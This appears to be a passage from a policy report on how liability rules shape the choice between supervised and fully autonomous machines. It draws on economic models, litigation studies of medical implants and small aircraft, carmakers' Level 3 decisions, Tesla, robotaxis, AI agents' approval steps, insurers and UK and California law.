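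The 29 percent figure depends on an assumed cost of improving safety, so it should not be read as a forecast. Dawid and Muehlheusser could not estimate that cost from market data and chose a value at which such a threshold would exist. Cheaper research would raise the threshold or remove it. The company in their model also has no rivals in autonomous cars, and competition could speed up the launch.

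They conclude that society does best if makers of autonomous cars have no more liability than other carmakers. However, this means accepting some dangerous cars at first. Their formulas imply that the first autonomous cars would have about 60 percent more accidents than conventional cars if the company had no additional liability, and about 20 percent more if it paid for 29 percent of the harm. People would buy them anyway because they value being driven. The benefits come later, as the company improves the cars and sells more of them.

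A negligence rule may work better than a fixed share. In the version Dawid and Muehlheusser examine, the company pays for all the harm if its cars fall short of a set safety standard, and for none of it if they meet the standard. This encourages early investment without making the cars less safe in the long run. It also leaves less room for excess blame, as long as courts apply the standard as written and do not treat every crash as proof that the company failed to meet it.

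### Charging the manufacturer when nobody was careless

Guerra and colleagues propose a rule for machines that still have a human operator. If only the operator was careless, the operator pays, and if only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the machine was defective. They call this manufacturer residual liability. If both were careless, the law can divide the loss between them in any of the usual ways without changing the main results.

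The analysis assumes that courts can tell whether people took proper care, that manufacturers compete on price, and that spending on research makes accidents rarer and human care less important. Operators and victims then take care to avoid paying for accidents, so the manufacturer expects to pay for nearly all those that remain. The manufacturer therefore gains from any research that costs less than the harm it prevents.

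This rule could also solve the problem of buyers who cannot judge safety. The manufacturer has to include its expected liability in the price. If $1 million of research prevents $3 million of liability, a manufacturer that does the research can charge less than one that does not. Buyers who choose the cheaper machine then get the safer one, even if they know nothing about the machines.

If the rule worked as intended, supervisors would be careful, manufacturers would pay for almost all the harm, and s would approach 1. A company would then need full autonomy to be only about 1.2 times as safe, even if buyers foresaw nothing. This goes beyond the paper, because Guerra and colleagues exclude machines with no human involved. It also assumes that the maker of the autonomous product pays for all its accidents.

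The weak point is the assumption about courts. In Avery's experiments, participants put most of the fault on drivers who had taken over from a machine only moments before a crash. If jurors saw such drivers as careless, the manufacturer could avoid paying, and s would fall again. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install equipment that records how operators behave, because proving an operator's negligence would save them money. Recording encourages operators to be careful, but manufacturers also have a reason to record the human's lapses in more detail than the machine's.

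*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests a standard that would help with AI agents. Courts would divide fault according to whether the person could exercise meaningful judgment, and would count missing records against a developer that controlled the logging. A user who had two seconds to approve a complicated plan would then bear little of the fault, and the developer would gain less by adding an approval button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes nearly the opposite situation today. The person who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, while whoever designed the faulty memory or retrieval system behind the error often cannot. Designers who expect to pay nothing have too little reason to prevent such errors.

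Careful operators may also use the machine too much, because they pay nothing for the accidents that happen despite their care. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could charge for each mile or operation, since machines can record their own use.

### Paying damages to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considers a future in which every car drives itself. He assumes that all crashes involve two cars, that manufacturers compete and that buyers understand how safe each car is. From these assumptions, he concludes that making manufacturers pay for all the harm their cars do to others would make the cars no safer than having no liability.

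Suppose Ann's and Bob's cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. With no liability, Ann bears her own $25,000 loss. If manufacturers are strictly liable, Bob's manufacturer pays Ann $25,000, which covers her loss. But her own manufacturer has to pay Bob $25,000, and it recovers the money from its customers, ideally through a fee for each mile. On average, Ann still pays $25,000 per crash, half of the cost to society.

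Ann therefore buys too little safety. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 improvement to a car prevents 0.025 accidents. The improvement is worth making because it saves society $1,250, but it saves Ann only $625. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to the victims. Each crash would then cost Ann $50,000, made up of her own $25,000 loss and another $25,000 paid through her manufacturer's fee. The improvement would save her $1,250, so she would buy it. She would also have the right incentive to avoid unnecessary journeys.

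The same arithmetic shows when excess blame matters. Suppose courts make manufacturers pay victims 1.21 times the harm. Ann's fee rises to about $30,000 per crash, but she also receives about $30,000 for her own $25,000 loss, so her net cost is still $25,000. Now suppose Bob drives himself, and each side has to pay for the other's $25,000 loss. Ann pays about $30,000 and receives $25,000, so the crash costs her about $30,000 once her own loss is included. Bob pays $25,000 and receives about $30,000, so it costs him about $20,000. Excess blame would thus discourage people from switching to driverless cars while many others still drove themselves. In Shavell's world, it would matter only when the victim was someone like a pedestrian, who owns no such car.

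Shavell thinks a negligence rule could produce safe cars if courts knew what to require, but people would travel too much because they would not pay for the harm to others. He also doubts that courts would know, for example, whether a car's sensors should be able to detect black ice. If companies have to pay for every accident, they can make such decisions themselves.

One objection is that victims would get nothing from the company that injured them. Shavell replies that they could buy insurance against their own losses, which costs less to administer than lawsuits. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who expect no compensation have no reason to sue. Shavell sees a related problem, that Ann and Bob could save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash, but he expects the cars' electronic records to reveal it. This seems a fair answer for collisions between connected cars, but it would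 work less well for an AI agent that gives bad financial advice, because its records may not show that anyone suffered a loss.

### Whether extra blame does more harm than good

The case against extra blame is that it delays machines that would save lives, as Rachlinski and Wistrich warn. In the example with 10,000 cars, each year the company keeps selling the supervised version instead of the autonomous one leads to 60 avoidable accidents and $6 million of harm.

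However, excess blame would cause only a small part of this delay. If buyers foresee their share, excess blame discourages full autonomy only when the autonomous product is less than about 1.2 times as safe as the supervised one, so full autonomy would have prevented at most 17 of every 100 accidents during the delay. If buyers foresee nothing, the autonomous product must be 3.7 times as safe before firms choose it, and removing the excess blame lowers this requirement to 3.0. Raising the maker's share for the supervised product from 33 to 50 percent instead would lower it to 2.4. Judges who want to avoid delaying safer machines should therefore worry at least as much about blaming supervisors too readily as about blaming machines too harshly.

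The case for extra blame is that companies do not pay for all the harm they cause. Some victims never sue, and others cannot prove what happened or find a lawyer willing to take a small claim. If a company pays for only 83 of every 100 equally serious injuries, charging it 1.21 times the harm in those cases makes its total payments about equal to the total harm. The excess blame in the judges' experiment would then be about right. Galasso and Luo allow for the chance that a victim does not sue but do not estimate it, so their work does not establish whether the real shortfall is close to 17 percent.

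This argument supports higher damages in general better than it supports extra blame for machines. Some victims of supervised products and human drivers also fail to sue. If the same share of harm goes uncompensated for every product, charging extra only for autonomous ones corrects their makers' spending on safety but still pushes companies toward supervision. Extra blame for machines makes sense as a correction only if the harm they cause is more likely to go uncompensated than harm caused by supervised products or human drivers.

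For driverless cars, the opposite seems more likely. A crash is hard to miss, the car may have recorded it, and the company behind the car can afford to pay damages. Harm from hiring software is much easier to overlook, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a program marked her down. If extra blame is meant to make up for lawsuits that are never brought, it would be most useful in cases like hiring. Yet in most of the experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

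## What firms have done about autonomy and liability

The strongest evidence that liability changes what companies make comes from medical implants and small aircraft, where the risk of lawsuits changed sharply and researchers could compare behavior before and after. Makers of cars, medical software and AI agents have made many of the choices between autonomy and supervision that the models predict. But they usually had other good reasons for those choices, and the link to jurors' blame is mostly an inference.

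### Medical implants

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw polymer. The number of suits filed against DuPont each year rose from 17 in 1989 to 135 by 1994. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Implants made up only a small part of these large suppliers' revenue, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

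Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new inventions. They sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories and compared implants with other devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had started the lawsuits. Before 1990 the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if it had kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36 percent.

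This comparison rules out causes that affected all medical devices, but patients might have become afraid of implants in particular. Galasso and Luo therefore looked at foreign implant makers, which sold to the same American patients and faced the same product-liability law, but could more easily buy polymers from suppliers abroad. Implant patenting by American firms fell relative to patenting by these foreign firms, so the loss of materials explains at least part of the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no role in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

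DuPont left the market, whereas firms in the models of autonomy choose between designs. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to many industries could similarly refuse to sell it for the few uses where lawsuits are most likely. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen, especially if the firms building the final products are small and could go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

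Lawsuits against the maker itself seem to have a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracked 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. The decline did not spread to the firm's other products, its patenting did not slow, and it resumed introducing new products soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

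Part of the delay may come from legal advice. A redesign can look like an admission that the original was defective, so lawyers recommend caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. This advice could discourage a carmaker from improving a driver-monitoring system that is already in dispute.

Other evidence suggests that liability can encourage invention. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, presumably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. The implant case was unusual because the risk fell on suppliers with little to gain from the product.

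### Small aircraft

American sales of small aircraft collapsed while lawsuits against their makers increased. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new aircraft to a 775 percent rise in the industry's liability expenses between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. This is the best historical example for the concern that liability can lead to deaths by keeping safer products off the market. But the deep recession of the early 1980s and competition from used planes, which last for decades, may also have reduced sales.

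Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, people can no longer sue the maker of a small aircraft once it is more than 18 years old. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making such planes, started again. The aviation journalist Warwick writes that the makers' trade association reported a rise in its members' shipments of piston aircraft from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 a few years later, and a 150 percent increase in research spending. This is weak evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because the report came from an industry that wanted the law and the American economy was booming at the time. The makers had sold about 14,000 piston aircraft in 1978, so even if the Act caused the entire recovery, it brought back only a small part of the old market.

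The more careful study of the Act, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), tests how owners and pilots behave when they lose the right to sue the maker. An aircraft's design does not change when it turns 18, the age at which the maker's liability ends, so the study could separate the effect of their behavior from that of design. In the published version, which Tabarrok summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the end of the maker's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the chance of an accident. Pilots flew somewhat less, especially at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

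This result supports leaving some responsibility with users, as several of the economic models recommend. It may not apply well to a supervised car, because a driver cannot simply decide to stay alert the way a pilot can decide not to fly at night.

These studies show that firms respond to the cost and risk of lawsuits, whether these come from hostile juries, strict law or legal fees. None of the studies measured jurors' attitudes or showed whether firms respond by keeping a human in charge.

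### Carmakers that gave up Level 3

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts much of the responsibility for a crash from the driver to the manufacturer. In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced it would accept this responsibility. Road & Track reported that the company would take "full legal responsibility" whenever its Drive Pilot system was active. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* describes a narrower promise, covering crashes caused by technological malfunctions. If a car hit a pedestrian because its designers had chosen a sensor that glare could blind, the company might argue nothing had malfunctioned. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a crash while control was passing between the car and the driver.

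The lawyers Nelson and Niehaus (2022) called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers and insurers. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only below 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, so the commitment can't have covered many serious crashes.

Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the 2026 version of its flagship S-Class and is replacing it with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can drive from door to door under supervision. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* that selected California owners will get it from December 2026, and the rest of the country in spring 2027. Two other carmakers have made similar decisions.

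| Company | What it dropped | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class | Little benefit to customers; certification state by state |
| BMW | Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series | Too little demand to make a profit |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive, before launch | Cost, difficulty of validation, limited interest |

The carmakers don't mention liability when they explain the shift to advanced Level 2 systems, but analysts at S&P Global (2026) consider it one of the main reasons. They also report that the German systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. In the earlier example with invented accident rates, the autonomous design added only $154 a year to the maker's liability for each car. If real figures are similar, few people would have bought these systems even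 if juries had been entirely lenient toward machines.

It is also hard to separate liability from the other reasons firms keep a driver supervising. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes says it would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power to turn its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 system. A car needs those backups when nobody is ready to take over after a failure, so relying on a supervising driver reduces the hardware a company must install as well as its liability. Regulation also favors supervised systems. S&P Global notes that under the international rules many countries follow, companies can introduce these systems widely once they have approval, whereas each country must write Level 3 into its own law.

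Mercedes is still pursuing autonomy. It plans a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz Move Forward With Planned Robotaxis* (2026) reports that it is developing driverless S-Class taxis with Nvidia and Uber. A company that mainly feared blame for its machines would be unlikely to choose a car with no driver. But the economic models predict this combination of supervision for private buyers and full autonomy for taxis. A simpler explanation is that a taxi firm saves a driver's wages and can keep its cars in familiar areas.

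### Tesla's names and driver monitoring

Tesla has changed the names of its driver-assistance products in ways that emphasize the driver's duty, under pressure from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. In November 2023 the department accused the company of misleading advertising, and Tesla later replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In December 2025 the department ruled that the name "Autopilot" was also misleading, and gave Tesla 60 days to act or have its license to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that the company discontinued the Autopilot product itself in January 2026.

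The Miami verdict of August 2025 may have made Tesla more willing to comply, since the plaintiffs had used its marketing against it, but the regulator's deadline is enough to explain the timing. The word "Supervised" could still help Tesla in court, although its effect on jurors is uncertain. In the Nevada experiments, telling participants that the driver had to oversee the car did not make them blame the company less.

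A regulator also prompted Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring. The older system checked for hands on the steering wheel, and AgriNews (2023) reports that some drivers found it easy to fool. In 2021 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Autopilot that came to focus on 322 crashes. Tesla then recalled its cars for a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the recall's subject as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". It lists 2,031,220 vehicles, almost 99 percent of which had received the update by January 2026.

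More recently, Tesla has relaxed its monitoring in some respects. According to Electrek, when someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether a new version of Full Self-Driving allowed texting at the wheel, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving is illegal in almost every state (Fortune, 2025), and Tesla's Model Y manual tells owners not to use a phone with Autopilot on. *Issue 412* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, reports that a 2026 version of Full Self-Driving warns inattentive drivers quickly in its fastest mode but allows long periods of phone use in its standard mode.

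Demand explains these changes better than the idea that Tesla designs its cars mainly to keep the blame on drivers. To many buyers, a car that lets them answer messages is worth more than one that repeatedly alerts them to watch the road. A company trying mainly to keep the blame on drivers would monitor them strictly, because strict monitoring prevents crashes and makes a driver who evades it look worse. Lax monitoring could give an injured person's lawyer evidence that the company knew drivers would look away.

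Tesla also advertises Full Self-Driving to people who may struggle to supervise it. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using the system to visit her family. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), injury lawyer Brian White says that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems make someone "a poor backup for the software". NHTSA raised a similar objection in a letter to Tesla about a function that recommended turning the system on when the driver might be unable to supervise it continuously. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a member of Congress asked NHTSA in September 2026 to act against misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

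Tesla sells private owners a system that seems to do much of the driving itself, but leaves them legally responsible for it. The economic models predict that firms will sell such a product if buyers underestimate the responsibility they are taking on. Nothing public shows that Tesla chose it for that reason, and another possible reason is that a Level 2 system needs less proof of safety than one that drives without human supervision.

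### Robotaxis, with no driver to blame

Robotaxi companies cannot blame a crash on a driver who should have been watching. Tesla joined them on September 3, 2026, when it started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards.

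Tesla went ahead despite a poor safety record. Osmonbekov reports that its earlier robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. That probably overstates the gap, because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers often don't. The prospect of bearing all the blame did not deter Tesla. This fits the economic models, in which a taxi business gains little legal protection from employing a driver.

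Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the best-known firm to have given up on robotaxis. In October 2023, one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. California suspended its permits that month, partly because the company had not been open with regulators, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, saying that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It moved the work into driver assistance for private cars.

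Lost permits, lost trust and years of further spending probably did far more to push General Motors away from full autonomy than the wish to have a human to blame. The reported settlement with the pedestrian was only about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion the company had spent on Cruise. General Motors has since announced a system for private cars, due in 2028, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road, so it has not ruled out accepting more responsibility.

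The crash also shows how a regulator can punish a company more severely than a jury would. The decision about Cruise's permits depended largely on how the company behaved afterwards, and a company that used only human drivers could have lost the public's trust in the same way. People may also have blamed Cruise too much for an accident that a human driver started, as one would expect from the experiments on blameless self-driving cars.

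### Medical software that leaves the decision to a doctor

If a medical AI system only advises a clinician, its maker can share the blame for harm with that clinician. American device rules give firms a separate reason to choose this design. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A firm that leaves the decision to a doctor may therefore avoid an expensive approval process.

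The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so makers of tools that look for brain bleeds need the regulator's permission whether the tool replaces the radiologist's reading or only marks suspicious scans for a radiologist to check. They must prove more to sell a tool that replaces the reading. Doctors also buy these tools, or influence the hospitals that do, and may not want one that replaces them.

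IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, took the opposite course. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized its system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system photographs the retina and gives a result without a specialist looking at the picture. The company said it would take responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors, and it bought malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, argued that family doctors should not be liable for a diagnosis they were not trained to check.

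This decision makes commercial sense if family doctors would otherwise refuse to use the machine for fear of being sued over its mistakes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors about AI tools for mental health, and found that they worried about legal liability. The doctors all worked for one health system, and 101 of the 143 invited did not take part. Still, their worry is evidence that a maker can attract buyers by accepting liability, as Mercedes also tried to do.

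### AI agents, chatbots and their insurers

AI agents that can spend money, send messages or change files often ask for the user's approval first. OpenAI and Anthropic say these steps protect against errors and against hidden instructions on web pages that could hijack the agent. That explanation is credible, because agents do make such mistakes. An approval step also creates a record that a person agreed to the action. The bail and handoff experiments suggest that jurors might put much of the blame on that person, but no public evidence shows that either company added the steps to shift blame to users. Both companies also let users turn off many of the prompts, which they would be less likely to do if they wanted to collect approvals.

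Firms address liability more openly in their contracts. In its consumer terms, OpenAI tells users to check the chatbot's answers before relying on them, and limits what it will pay to $100 or the user's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, arguing in part that he had broken the usage rules in its terms.

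In this case the attempt to shift responsibility to the user is documented, but its cause is less clear, because software companies wrote similar terms decades before anyone studied blame for AI. Such terms bind only people who accept them, so they don't bind a stranger whom an agent defames or defrauds.

Insurers have also begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business liability policies.

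Hostile jurors could be one reason for insurers to drop AI coverage, but a more basic one is that many claims could arrive at once. Insurers can cover 10,000 human drivers because the drivers rarely all crash in the same week, whereas 10,000 businesses using the same AI model could all suffer from the same fault together. A business that loses its coverage must bear the risk itself, and might respond by requiring an employee to approve whatever the AI does. Liability could therefore also lead to human supervision even if nobody blamed machines unfairly.

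### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

Lawmakers can decide who will be responsible for a machine before it hurts anyone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars the government authorizes as self-driving. While the car is driving itself, the person at the wheel, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The company that obtained the authorization must answer to the regulator instead. If nobody on board is in charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator has separate duties. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

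The Act also requires the car to give the user-in-charge enough warning before handing over control, and the immunity continues until the warning period ends. A driver who had only an instant to react would therefore be immune from prosecution, although participants in Avery's experiments put most of the fault on such drivers.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective, but a victim who was careless can lose part of the compensation. Disputes over blame are therefore mainly between companies, and British judges normally decide them without a jury.

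Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. This rules out the kind of defense that Air Canada tried over its chatbot. But defendants can still argue that someone else, including the user, was at fault, so the law does little to stop jurors from shifting blame from the machine to the person nearest to it.

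The British approach reduces uncertainty, but it makes the boundary between supervised and self-driving cars more important. A company that gets its car authorized as self-driving takes on responsibility that would otherwise belong to the driver, but the driver remains responsible if the company sells nearly the same car as a driver-assistance system. The Act makes it an offense to market such a system in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself, which may stop companies from promoting cars as self-driving without taking on that responsibility. But the Act doesn't require companies to apply for authorization, and Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis have already shown that carmakers may prefer to sell systems that leave the driver responsible.
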